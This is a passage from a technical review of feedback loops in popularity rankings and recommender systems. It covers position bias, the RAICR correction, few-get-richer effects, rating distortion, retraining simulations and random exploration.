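It catches up on average if this exceeds one half. Subtracting r/2 from both sides leaves (1 − r) × (1 − p) × s > (1 − r)/2, and dividing by (1 − r) × (1 − p) gives

s > 1 / (2 × (1 − p)).

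The random picks cancel out because they help both answers equally. Above the threshold, the better answer gains votes faster from either position and is sure to rise to the top eventually. Below it, whichever answer is on top gains votes faster, so an early lead tends to last.

At p = 0.05, the better answer needs 52.6% of people to prefer it without position bias. At p = 0.2 it needs 62.5%, and at p = 0.5 it needs 100%, so nothing short of unanimous preference guarantees the right order. The earlier example of two equally good songs, in which the upper one gets 60% of the clicks, corresponds to p = 0.2 without random picks. Its threshold was 60% rather than 62.5% because, in that example, position multiplied a song's chances instead of capturing a fixed share of visitors.

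The threshold also explains why Music Lab's middling songs were the least predictable. A very good or very bad song differs enough from most of its rivals to be ranked correctly against them, while songs of similar quality can get stuck in either order. Hiding the popularity label would help in the two-answer experiment by lowering the threshold from about 63% to 53%.

Position bias varies with the type of question, however, so a designer cannot look up a single value for it. With the label in place, p was about 0.15 on questions about the ratio of two lengths or areas and 0.36 on questions about numbers of dots, which correspond to thresholds of 59% and 78%. Burghardt and colleagues note that their subjects' choices resembled earlier data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but a list of two numerical answers to a small puzzle is far simpler than most real lists.

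### Head starts of 10 and 200 votes

Burghardt and colleagues simulated voters with p = 0.2 and r = 0.09, close to the values they had measured with the label. One answer was exactly right and the other was wrong by an adjustable amount. The worse answer started either tied with the better one or ahead by 10 or 200 votes, a lead it could have gained by being posted earlier. They recorded which answer was on top after 50, 500 and 20,000 votes.

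When the two answers were close in quality and the worse one started with a few more votes, it usually stayed first. Even when they started with equal votes, the worse answer was often still on top after 20,000 votes. When the quality difference was above the threshold, the popularity ranking eventually put the better answer first.

The better answer can take a long time to catch up, though. If 70% of people would prefer it, it gets about 55% of the votes while ranked second at these settings. Its deficit shrinks by about 11 votes for every 100 cast, so closing a 10-vote gap takes roughly 90 votes in total, and closing a 200-vote gap takes about 1,800, more than many pages ever receive.

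The researchers also tested recency ranking, which puts the most recently chosen answer first. An early lead cannot become permanent because the ranking depends only on the last vote, but the ranking never settles either. According to their formula, the better answer ranks first 68% of the time in the long run if 70% of people prefer it, but only 59% if 60% do. Recency ranking did better than popularity ranking when the answers were close in quality, and worse when they were far apart.

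### RAICR, a correction for position

Burghardt and colleagues proposed an algorithm called RAICR, for "Rectifying Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking". It uses the choice model in reverse, inferring from the votes how many people prefer each answer when position plays no part:

1. The site estimates p and r, for example with a small experiment in which it randomises the order.
2. For each answer, the site records how many votes were cast while the answer was first and how many of those the answer won. It keeps a separate record for the time the answer spent in second place.
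3. For any candidate value of s, the model gives the chance of winning a vote in each position. The algorithm finds the value of s that makes the recorded votes most likely.
4. The answer with s above 0.5 goes first, and the site repeats the calculation as new votes come in.

Suppose answer A has been ranked above answer B for all 1,000 votes so far and has won 520 of them, with p = 0.2 and no random picks. A popularity ranking leaves A on top, 520 to 480. But if the two were equally good, the answer in first place should have won 600 votes. Solving 0.2 + 0.8 × s = 0.52, where s is the share of voters who prefer A, gives s = 0.4. So 60% of voters prefer B, and RAICR moves B to the top. In effect, a vote for the second answer counts for more than a vote for the first because the voter chose it despite its lower position.

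In the simulations, RAICR did at least as well as the popularity ranking after 20 to 50 votes, and often better. Its advantage was larger after 500 votes, and after 20,000 its order was nearly always right. It beat recency ranking throughout. The simulated voters behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results show what the correction can achieve if the model is right. The researchers did not run RAICR on a live site.

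They did test wrong parameter values. Assuming r = 0 when the true value was 0.09 made almost no difference. When they also assumed p = 0.2 and the true value was 0.1 or 0.3, RAICR still beat the popularity ranking in most cases. The exception was a true p of 0.1 with a level start, where the two were comparable after 20 votes and RAICR was slightly worse after 20,000.

In the model, if the true p is 0.3 and the site assumes 0.2, an answer in first place stays there as long as at least 43% of people prefer it, so some worse answers remain on top. This is still better than the popularity ranking, which would keep an answer in first place even if only 29% preferred it. If the true p is 0.1, the site corrects too much. A better answer that 53% prefer then looks worse than its rival when it is in first place and better when it is in second, so the two may keep changing places.

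RAICR works only for two options. Burghardt and colleagues point out that longer lists bring new biases, such as the decoy effect, in which a third, inferior option makes one of the others look better. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) applies a similar idea to answers at many ranks in online communities. Its method estimates how rank and the balance of earlier votes affect the chance that the next vote is positive. It can then calculate what that chance would have been at another rank, or if the earlier votes had been evenly split.

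### Longer lists

A popularity ranking with many items settles under fairly general conditions. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, proved that the order stops changing with probability 1 if being ahead helps in every pair of items. This means that either each item gains faster on average whenever it leads the other, or one item does and can also pull ahead from a tie. Rankings on both sides of Burghardt and colleagues' threshold meet this condition.

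The proof considers one pair at a time. Whenever an item takes the lead, it has at least a fixed chance ε of keeping it forever. The chance that it takes and loses the lead m times is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. If ε = 0.05, the chance that it takes and loses the lead a hundred times is less than 1%.

This result guarantees that the ranking settles, but not that the final order is good. Several final orders may be possible, and which one occurs can depend on where the ranking starts and on chance. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes an extreme case in which users respond only to position. The ranking still settles, but the final order is unrelated to quality.

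Some information about quality can survive even when individual pairs lock in wrongly. In a model by Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, people compare random pairs of items one after another. Each person has a private impression, which is right with a probability above one half, and also hears what earlier people said about the same pair. Once one side leads by two votes, it is rational for everyone afterwards to ignore their own impression and follow the majority. If impressions are right with probability π, the pair locks in the correct order with probability

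1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)²).

For π = 0.7 this is 84%, so about one pair in six is wrong forever, however many people take part.

A very good item still wins most of its comparisons, since it has many opponents and only some of the pairs lock in wrongly. Haddadan and Gao proved that an algorithm can combine all the locked-in pairs into a shortlist of the top items whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of items. The list can be even shorter if a few stubborn people always report their own impression. The model has no position bias, because people see one pair at a time. For popularity rankings, it shows only the value of comparing each item with many others.

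### The few-get-richer effect

With many items, a popularity ranking can also systematically favour one class of items. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, studied lists with two classes of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources, and found that a class can attract more clicks in total when it has fewer items.

In the model, some users favour one class, some favour the other, and the rest are equally interested in both. Each step up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by β. The crucial assumption is that interest in a class is divided among its items. If a list has 3 dog pictures and 17 cat pictures, and there is no position bias, a user equally interested in both has a 1 in 6 chance of clicking each dog picture and a 1 in 34 chance of clicking each cat picture.

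A dog picture can therefore overtake a cat picture directly above it if the advantage of belonging to a small class exceeds β. For users with equal interest in both classes, this happens when the number of dog pictures is below M / (1 + β), where M is the length of the list. The dog pictures then rise to the top, where their position gets them still more clicks. Germano and colleagues proved that the smaller class ends up with more than half of all clicks if few users have a strong preference for either class.

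In a test of the effect, 786 people on Mechanical Turk each clicked on one of 20 buttons to see and rate a picture. The dog pictures started at the bottom. In four groups the order followed popularity, and in four matching groups it never changed.

| Dog pictures in the list | Clicks on dogs, popularity ranking | Clicks on dogs, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
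| 3 | 71% | 27% |

Under the popularity ranking, three dog pictures attracted more clicks than 17 did, but in the fixed order they attracted fewer. The dip from 76% to 71% breaks the expected pattern, but the group with eight dog pictures happened to include more people who called themselves dog persons, 64 out of 99 against 56 out of 101. When Germano and colleagues fitted their model to the data and simulated groups with equal numbers of dog persons, the share rose steadily from 47% to 75% as the number of dog pictures fell.

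Each group was a single run of about 100 people, so the experiment does not measure how much the outcome varies between runs. The fitted β was 1.22, which would let up to nine dog pictures out of 20 rise to the top if users had no strong preferences. But only 15% of participants said they were neither cat nor dog persons, so the proof does not strictly cover this experiment. The simulations with fitted values are therefore better support.

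The effect differs from an unlucky early lead because it pushes every run in the same direction. A ranking can be stable across runs and still put items on top because they have few competitors of their own kind. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some unreliable news sources could increase total traffic to those that remain, if enough readers seek out that kind of source. They suggest that a ranking algorithm should account for how many items each class contains.

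### Average ratings

One possible advantage of star ratings over click counts is that a good item with few ratings can still have a high average. Earlier work suggested that averages correct themselves given enough raters, but *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) showed that this depends on who is open to influence.

In their model each person has an opinion of an item on a scale from 0 to 1, sees the current average, and gives a rating between the two:

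rating = λ × current average + (1 − λ) × own opinion.

The influence parameter λ can differ from person to person. If it has no correlation with people's opinions, the average converges to the true mean, which is what the item would get if everyone rated it independently. Early flukes and short bursts of fake ratings then fade away. Otherwise the average converges to

true mean − Cov(λ, own opinion) / (1 − mean of λ),

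where the covariance, Cov, is positive if people with high opinions are the more easily influenced and negative if people with low opinions are.

If half of a hotel's guests would rate it 0.9 and the other half 0.5, its true mean is 0.7. Suppose the satisfied guests are hardly influenced by others' opinions (λ = 0.2), while the disappointed ones are influenced more (λ = 0.6). The average rating then settles at about 0.77. A second hotel with a true mean of 0.74, whose guests are all equally open to influence, stays at 0.74 and ranks below the first, although its guests like it more.

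The order of items remains correct in general only if the distortion is the same for every item. Kontalexi and colleagues note that this is true if influence and opinion are uncorrelated, but rarely otherwise. In the hotel example, the wrong order would be stable across runs because each hotel's average has only one possible long-run value.

The average rating can have several possible long-run values when its influence on raters also depends on its current level. If people give less weight to an average the further it is from their own opinion, there is still only one such value. If they give more weight to a distant average, perhaps because they suspect that their own experience was unusual, a polarised group can have two. When Kontalexi and colleagues simulated 10,000 such raters and changed only their order of arrival, the average sometimes settled at the higher value and sometimes at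 the lower one.

These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't show how often real raters fall into each case. The model also assumes that an item keeps receiving ratings regardless of its average rating. In a system that sorts by rating, an item with a poor early average might lose the exposure it needs to recover.

### Popularity that lasts for a while

In all the popularity-ranking models above, the system adds up all clicks since the start. A lead then grows roughly in proportion to the number of clicks, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root, so overtaking becomes less and less likely. Systems that respond mainly to recent activity can behave differently.

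*Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) models users who follow competing channels on a video platform. In each period, a user's chance of engaging with a channel is a weighted average of how many of the user's contacts engaged with it in the previous period, its share of all engagement in that previous period, and its quality, which has weight γ.

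If γ is zero and influence can travel between any two users, one channel eventually gets all the attention and keeps it forever. Any channel with at least one engaged user at the start can win. If γ is above zero and every channel has some quality, no monopoly is permanent. Even when everyone watches a single channel, there is a small chance in each period that someone will try another or stop watching, and occasionally such a change grows until a different channel takes over.

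Such a takeover may not happen for a long time. The expected time before anyone departs from a complete monopoly is proportional to 1/γ, so cutting γ, the weight on quality, to a tenth makes this wait about ten times as long. As γ approaches zero, the system spends almost all its time in one monopoly or another. An observer who watched for a few months might wrongly conclude that the top channel's lead was permanent.

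In Ravazzi and colleagues' model, each channel's average popularity over a very long period is the same in every run, but the channel on top at a given moment can differ. In simulations with 500 users and five channels, popularity closely followed quality when γ, the weight on quality, was 0.8. When γ was 0.1, a lower-quality channel could become very popular in some runs. Guaranteeing every channel a small share η of the platform's exposure prevents permanent monopolies, even when γ is zero. It also shortens temporary monopolies to a length of order 1/(γ + η).

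They compared the model with weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube between June 2020 and July 2023. Each channel's share of views fluctuated from week to week, but its average over time levelled off for most channels, as expected under the model when γ is above zero. The exceptions were *Le Parisien* and *Le HuffPost*, one of which trended up and the other down. This is a weak test of the model because many other processes also make averages level off, including one in which viewers have steady habits and popularity has no effect on later views. The data also contain no monopoly whose duration could be compared with 1/γ.

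## Simulations of recommenders retrained on their own recommendations, 2018 to 2026

Personalised recommenders give each user a different list, so researchers can't ask which item ends up on top and whether it belongs there, as they can with a popularity ranking that everyone shares. They ask whether users' choices become more alike, whether each user's choices narrow, and how many items disappear from view. They mostly track whether these measures level off or keep moving as the system retrains. This is a weaker test than stability under retraining, because the model and its lists can keep changing after the measures level off.

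### Why researchers simulate

Real records cannot show what users would have chosen without the loop, and few platforms share their records. Field experiments also tend to be short, while the loop's effects may appear only after many rounds of retraining. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* that long experiments are hard to control because the algorithms under test keep changing the conditions in which users respond.

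In a simulation, researchers train a recommender on real or invented records, let artificial users choose from its lists, add those choices to the records, and retrain. They can then rerun the simulation with the same users and change one thing, such as the algorithm. But they must also write the rule by which users choose, and the results depend on that rule as well as on the recommender.

### Users who become more alike

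Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, invented both the users and the items. Each simulated community had 100 users and ran for 1,000 steps, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user had a fixed utility for each item, meaning the benefit the user would get from it, and knew about 98% of that utility in advance. At each step the user took the item with the highest value of

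(position in the list)^(−0.8) × known utility.

A tenth-place item therefore needed about 6.3 times the known utility of the first-place item to beat it. Users could take each item only once.

The researchers compared six ways of ordering the items. Four were working methods, including a popularity ranking and matrix factorisation. The other two, a random order and an ideal order based on the true utilities, served as benchmarks.

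The loop made users' choices more alike, both across the whole community and among users with similar tastes, without a corresponding gain in utility. More rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. Users who did relatively badly tended to be those whose choices had converged most, so an average over all users would hide some of the harm. Since each item's utility to each user never changed, a shift in taste cannot explain the convergence.

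Chaney and colleagues call the cause algorithmic confounding, which means treating the ranking's effects as users' tastes, as the two-song site did. Matrix factorisation also uses one person's choices to predict another's, so an error about one user can spread to predictions for others.

The simulation may understate the value of recommendations. Its users already know 98% of an item's utility, so they have little to learn from a recommender, which can help them mainly by moving good items up the list. Real listeners usually know much less about an unfamiliar song.

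In 2020, Masoud Mansoury and colleagues found in simulations that the feedback loop amplified popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items too often.

### More even baskets from fewer products

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping with seven recommenders, retrained monthly. They started from real purchases that American Amazon customers had volunteered. After filtering, the data covered 2,191 customers and 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a purchase comes from the recommended list, from 0 to 1.

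At the end of each run they calculated two kinds of Gini coefficient. The collective coefficient measures how unevenly all purchases fall across products. The individual coefficient measures how unevenly one customer's purchases fall across the products that customer bought.

Individuals' purchases were more even at higher adoption. The average individual coefficient was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at zero, depending on the recommender. But collective diversity fell for most recommenders, by as much as 28%.

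At full adoption, LightGCN, a method that learns from the network of links between users and items, recommended only the 20 most popular products. Each customer spread their purchases more evenly, but over the same 20 products as everyone else, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by 110%. With NeuMF, a neural extension of matrix factorisation, average overlap fell by 33% and collective diversity stayed about the same.

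The individual coefficient measures evenness rather than variety, so a customer who buys coffee ten times and nothing else scores 0, as does one who buys ten different products once each.

In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues repeated the work with eight recommenders and added the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At the end of the runs, higher adoption rates again generally went with more even individual choices, weakly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same users from month to month, they found that individual choices became less even, at every adoption rate and in both datasets.

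Both results can be true because the first analysis compares different adoption rates on the same date, while the second tracks a single adoption rate over time. For example, the average coefficient could rise from 0.50 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 among people who always follow them. The followers would end with more even purchases (0.50 against 0.60), even though purchases had become less even in both groups.

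Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the feedback loop, but their own control runs count against this. At an adoption rate of 0, nobody chooses from the recommendations, and individual choices still became less even along a similar path. The rule for unassisted choices could explain at least part of the decline. It gives each user a shortlist made up of popular items (40%), items the user already chooses often (40%) and untried items (20%). Each item on the shortlist then gets a score of

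c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise,

where c is the user's average number of interactions, G is the user's individual Gini coefficient, s is the item's popularity and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The term c is the same for every item, so it has no effect on the choice. A user with uneven habits has a high G and so gives popularity more weight, which can make those habits more uneven still, with no recommender involved.

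The February paper therefore undermines the idea that recommendations make a person's choices increasingly diverse, but it does not show that they cause the narrowing. The evidence on collective concentration is stronger because concentration changed with the adoption rate. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective coefficient was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption for Amazon, but it changed little for Last.fm. Concentration grew more slowly over the two years in both datasets, so it may have been approaching a ceiling.

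### Restaurants in four American cities

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, separated the effect of retraining from the effect of the algorithm by running each algorithm both with and without it. They used phone location records from the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago areas, and simulated 4,000 residents in each area except Chicago, where they simulated 8,000. Residents kept the times of their real trips, and the simulation changed only where they went to eat:

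1. The algorithm ranks the food venues that are within a realistic distance and still have room that week. A venue is full once it reaches 1.5 times its real number of visits.
2. The resident picks one of the top 20, with a higher chance for venues with higher scores.
3. At the end of each week, the algorithm retrains on the last four months of visits, including the visits it caused.

The simulation ran for about three years. In the control version, the algorithm trained only once, at the start. The table gives the results for Boston. Accuracy measures, from 0 to 1, how close to the top the algorithm ranks the venues that people actually went on to visit. A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident went there in the previous three months.

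| Algorithm | Basis of the ranking | Accuracy | Venues unvisited without retraining | Venues unvisited with weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | Venues that attract the same visitors | 0.308 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | Visits by the most similar residents | 0.271 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

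Across the four areas, between 21% and 71% of venues lost all their simulated visitors with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Weng and colleagues calculate retraining's share of the loss as the difference between the percentages with and without retraining, divided by the percentage with retraining. For UR-POI in Boston, this is (45.8 − 15.1) / 45.8, or 67%. The share was between 55% and 75% for every algorithm in every area.

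The loss builds up because a venue with no visits for four months drops out of the training data. The algorithm then stops recommending it, and residents who go only where the algorithm sends them cannot put it back in the data. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues kept growing over the three years with retraining, but levelled off within weeks without it. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose their visitors because they had few to begin with.

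The size of these losses depends on the assumption that residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, and fewer venues went unvisited when Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston. A venue that lost all its simulated visitors would not necessarily close, because the data for each area included at least 65,000 other people whose real visits continued. The four main algorithms each left at least a fifth of venues unvisited, but LightGCN, which the researchers tested in Boston as an extra comparison, left 17.8%. Choosing at random among the venues within reach left only 3% unvisited, so limits on distance and capacity cannot explain the losses.

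Retraining also exaggerated the differences between algorithms. The researchers measured how evenly each resident's time at venues was spread among people from four income groups. Even without retraining, UR-POI made residents more segregated by income than they really were, while UserKNN and Markov made them less segregated. Retraining widened both gaps. UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm on past data, produced the most segregation in every area, 15% to 21% above the real level.

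To keep more venues in circulation, Weng and colleagues tested a re-ranking step called tail-boost. It replaces each venue's score s with

(1 − λ) × s + λ × u, where u = 1 / log(2 + n).

Here n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the last four months, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The algorithm first rescales s and u to the same range. Before this rescaling, u (computed with natural logarithms) is 0.91 for a venue with one visitor and 0.22 for a venue with 98.

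In Boston, tail-boost cut the number of unvisited venues by 54% to 75% while reducing accuracy by less than 15%. Segregation fell under three of the four algorithms and rose by about 1% under Markov. The loss of accuracy comes partly from the test, which measures how well an algorithm predicts where people went before and doesn't count venues that stay in use.

An alternative called xQuAD had a much smaller effect. It matches the share of less popular venues in each person's list to the share in that person's past visits. That share is usually small, so the lists hardly changed, and the results ranged from 9% fewer unvisited venues to 1% more. The comparison suggests that a correction based on each user's history can preserve the imbalance it is meant to remove.

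### Early luck on a social network

Venues in these simulations start with a real record of visits. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) used no such record and simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days. Posts had no assigned quality, and users reacted at random. Each feed showed ten posts from the last 72 hours, and users were equally likely to pick any of the ten, so there was no position bias within the feed.

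When the feed ranked posts by total reactions, it recommended fewer than 2% of them. A post's reaction count after ten hours had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its exposure during the rest of its 72 hours. Its later exposure was therefore almost settled within ten hours, although the reactions contained no information about the post itself. Part of this correlation probably comes from the many posts that never entered a feed, which had neither early reactions nor later exposure.

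The result shows that a popularity ranking can lock in an order even when the posts are equal in quality and there is no position bias within the list. Showing only the top ten posts is enough, because posts outside the top ten can't collect reactions. When the feed ranked posts from followed accounts first, ordered by popularity, the correlation reached only about 0.5.

With collaborative filtering, which recommends posts that users with similar histories liked, the correlation was close to zero and 99.7% of posts appeared in someone's feed. Morini and colleagues warn that these results do not prove that real collaborative filtering is free of popularity bias. The simulated users reacted at random and old posts kept expiring, so the algorithm had no lasting pattern of popularity to learn.

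### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to write descriptions of users, to invent extra training data or to pick the recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) presents a framework that follows these three uses through five rounds of retraining, with data on films, books and local businesses. By default, the framework counts every recommended item as consumed.

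The systems that used a language model for descriptions or extra data recommended items that were more popular than the ones users had chosen. The system that let the model pick the items did not clearly do so at first. Popularity bias generally grew over the five rounds. Between 4% and 13% of the recommendations from the system that let the model pick were invalid, including titles that did not exist. This system ran on OPT-6.7B, a small and old model, so its error rates may not apply to current models.

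Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history the language model gave the most weight when it chose new recommendations. For 86% to 92% of users, that item was one of the system's own earlier recommendations. This is partly due to the design, because every new item in the history came from the system. In a second version, half of the new items were real choices, and the figure fell to between 45% and 65%.

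Real choices also changed the trend in accuracy. On the film data, the share of users' actual choices that the system recommended fell by up to 6% over five rounds in the default version but rose by 24% in the mixed version. This fits the idea that choices made outside the list weaken the feedback loop, although a model that receives real new data should improve anyway.

Yang and colleagues instead used the language model to simulate the users. Each simulated shopper had a written profile based on real Amazon purchases, which the model read before choosing one of five recommended products. The model revised the profile every five rounds so that the shopper's tastes could change. The researchers compared two recommenders that score each product separately with two "generative" ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence.

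After 15 rounds with office products, the average overlap between two users' lists was 0.22 and 0.14 for the two scoring recommenders, and 0.11 and 0.06 for the two generative ones. With toys, one generative recommender had the lowest overlap (0.01) and the other had the highest (0.06), so the generative recommenders did not consistently produce less overlap. The range of product categories in users' lists narrowed in most cases under both kinds of recommender.

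### How the simulated users shape the results

| Study | How users choose from the list | Choices from outside the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | By their own tastes and the item's position | New items mixed into the list |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | In proportion to the recommender's scores | Set by the adoption rate |
| Weng and colleagues | In proportion to the recommender's scores | None in the main runs |
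| Morini and colleagues | At random | None |
| Park and colleagues | They take every item | None, or half |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model decides from a profile | None |

Only the users in Chaney's and Yang's simulations choose from the list according to their own tastes. In the Barlacchi and Weng simulations, a user who follows the recommendations prefers whatever the recommender scores highest, so the user can rarely correct its mistakes. Real users can ignore a bad suggestion, which would slow the loop if the system learned from being ignored. These simulations are therefore better at showing how a loop could concentrate choices than at predicting how much it will do so on a real platform.

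Most of these simulations also cannot show whether the outcome is bad for users. Chaney and colleagues could measure lost utility because they had assigned every user a true utility for every item. A rising Gini coefficient or growing overlap between users does not by itself show harm, because some concentration would be appropriate if a few items were better.

Findings about an algorithm in one simulation often don't hold in another. LightGCN concentrated purchases on 20 products in the Amazon simulation, but in Boston it left fewer venues unvisited than any of the four main algorithms. Restaurants fill up and diners travel only so far, so they can't all go to the same 20 places. Methods based on similar users left the most venues unvisited in all four urban areas, yet a method of the same kind showed nearly every post in Morini and colleagues' social network.

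Comparisons between algorithms within one simulator are more reliable than the absolute figures. When Weng and colleagues varied the adoption rate and the capacity of venues in Boston, the ranking of the algorithms by segregation stayed the same, although the number of unvisited venues changed. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, also did comparatively well at keeping less popular items in use in both the February 2026 Barlacchi simulations and the urban ones. These studies are not fully independent, because Luca Pappalardo is an author of both Barlacchi papers, the urban study and the social network study, and the simulations share some of their design.

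The studies agree most widely that retraining tends to concentrate choices on fewer items. Chaney's invented communities, Mansoury's simulations and the urban study all support this, though the effect was weak on Last.fm. The studies agree less about whether individual users' choices become more diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues found in 2025 that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell, and they note that a field experiment at an online retailer had the same result. Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse.

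Very few of these results concern stability across runs. The share of unvisited venues in the urban study had a margin of error of at most 0.3 percentage points over five runs, but the unvisited venues themselves could differ each time. Testing whether they do requires comparing each item's outcome between runs, as Burghardt and Lerman did with their simulated users.

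## Random exposure and causal correction, 2005 to 2026

A recommender that learns from its own recommendations has little data on the items it rarely shows. Its operator can collect better data by showing some items at random, or keep the existing data and correct for how the ranking skewed it. Many random items are worse than the system's usual choices, so users are immediately worse off. Correction avoids this harm, but it cannot show what people think of items they never saw. Most studies of these remedies test whether recommendations get better, not whether they are stable in any of the four senses. The main exception is Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, which also tests stability across runs.

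### Random places for new search results

A new web page has few visits, so a search engine that ranks by popularity lists it near the bottom, where it gets few more, however good it is. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) called this the entrenchment problem and proposed giving some places in the results to randomly chosen pages that nobody had visited yet.

Researchers tested random placement of unopened items on a website with 1,000 jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers visited the site and could rate each item "funny", "neutral" or "not funny". The site replaced every item within 30 days, so there were always new ones. The researchers split the visitors at random into two groups with separate vote counts. One group saw the items in order of funny votes. The other group saw them ranked the same way, except that items nobody had opened yet appeared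 in random order from 21st place down. Over the last 15 days, the funny share of all votes was about 60% higher in the group with random placement.

Visits fell roughly as rank^(−3/2), so an item starting in 21st place would get about 330 times as many visits as one in 1,000th place. The top 20 places stayed in order of popularity, so visitors lost little. However, votes within a group affected what later visitors in that group saw, so each group was a single run, and the experiment does not show how much of the 60% was luck.

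Pandey and colleagues then used simulations to design a ranking method for search engines. For each place in the list, the engine picks a random unvisited page with probability r, and otherwise picks the next most popular page. Drawing only from unvisited pages worked better than drawing from all pages. In a simulated community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 visits a day, r = 0.1 was enough to achieve most of the possible gain in the average quality of the pages people visited. The engine could exempt the first result, which users expect to stay the same.

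With the recipe, good pages become popular sooner but then get somewhat fewer visits, because they lose places to newer pages. Randomness was unnecessary when traffic was very heavy, at about 1,000 visits a day to the average page, because users then found the good pages anyway. In this model, any page that lasts long enough becomes as popular as its quality warrants, so randomness only speeds up discovery. The simulations therefore cannot show whether randomness would correct a ranking that had locked in the wrong order.

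### Greedy and epsilon-greedy recommendations

Burghardt and Lerman tested random exposure in a personalised recommender with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. Each user has a fixed probability of choosing each item when the system recommends it:

β + (1 − β) × m,

where m measures how well the item matches the user's tastes, from 0 to 1, and β is the chance that the user takes the item regardless of taste. If β is 0.4, items with matches of 0.1 and 0.5 have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.70. Choices then reveal much less about tastes than they would if β were 0.

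The simulation runs as follows:

1. The system starts with responses for 0.1% of the 800,000 pairs of users and items. That is 800 responses, or an average of four per item and one for every five users.
2. It fits a matrix factorisation model and recommends one item to each user.
3. Each user takes or declines the item. The system records the answer, retrains on all the data so far, and never recommends that item to that user again.
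4. The cycle repeats until every user has seen every item.

Burghardt and Lerman compared four strategies for choosing the item in step 2. They measured prediction error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the user's answer (1 for yes and 0 for no).

| Strategy | Item recommended | Prediction error | Gini coefficient of popularity | Items chosen by a given time |
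|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The top prediction | Fell slowly | Often the highest | Fewer than with epsilon-greedy |
| Epsilon-greedy | Usually the top prediction, but a random item with probability epsilon | Fell quickly, almost to the level of random | Generally lower than greedy | The most, apart from perfect knowledge |
| Random | Any item the user has not seen | Fell quickly | Generally lower than greedy | Fewer than with epsilon-greedy |
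| Perfect knowledge | The item with the highest true probability | Nothing to learn | High at first, then fell steadily | The most |

Halfway through, an item's popularity agreed much better from run to run under epsilon-greedy than under greedy recommendation, as it did with the item's true appeal. Both kinds of agreement weakened as β rose. With perfect knowledge, the system began by recommending the few best items, so popularity was very unequal at first.

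Greedy recommendation makes popularity depend on the starting data because each item starts with only four responses. An item that half of all users would choose has a 31% chance of getting at most one yes from four responses, and an item that only a quarter would choose has a 26% chance of getting two or more. A greedy system can therefore easily start by recommending the worse of the two. When it overrates an item, it shows the item to many users and corrects its estimate from their refusals, but it doesn't show an item it underrates, so that mistake goes uncorrected. Another run starts with different responses and so underrates different items.

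Personalisation offers little protection if the model is very simple. Burghardt and Lerman consider a model with one number for each user and one for each item. The item's number determines the order, so every user gets the same ranking and one unlucky estimate affects them all. Their actual model used five numbers instead of one, which allows different orders for different users, but it still estimated them from 800 responses. Occasionally recommending items at random gives underrated items new responses, which also improve predictions for similar users and items.

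Users chose more items overall with these random recommendations than under the greedy strategy. The gain was very small, though statistically significant, in a variant where β differed at random for every pair of user and item. A matrix factorisation model cannot predict such differences well, so better data helped it less.

The simulation is a limited guide to real systems. It shows one item at a time, so it has no position bias, and its users never leave after a bad recommendation. Burghardt and Lerman report no comparison of different values of epsilon, so the results do not show how much randomness is enough. Each run also drew new user tastes, which would normally make agreement between runs hard to interpret, but they report that keeping the same tastes made no significant difference. They warn that random items could be poor or even harmful, and suggest drawing them from a vetted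 set. The simulation may also understate the problem, because its greedy system eventually has to show everyone all 200 items, whereas a service with millions of items may never show the ones it underrates.

### The cost of exploration on live platforms

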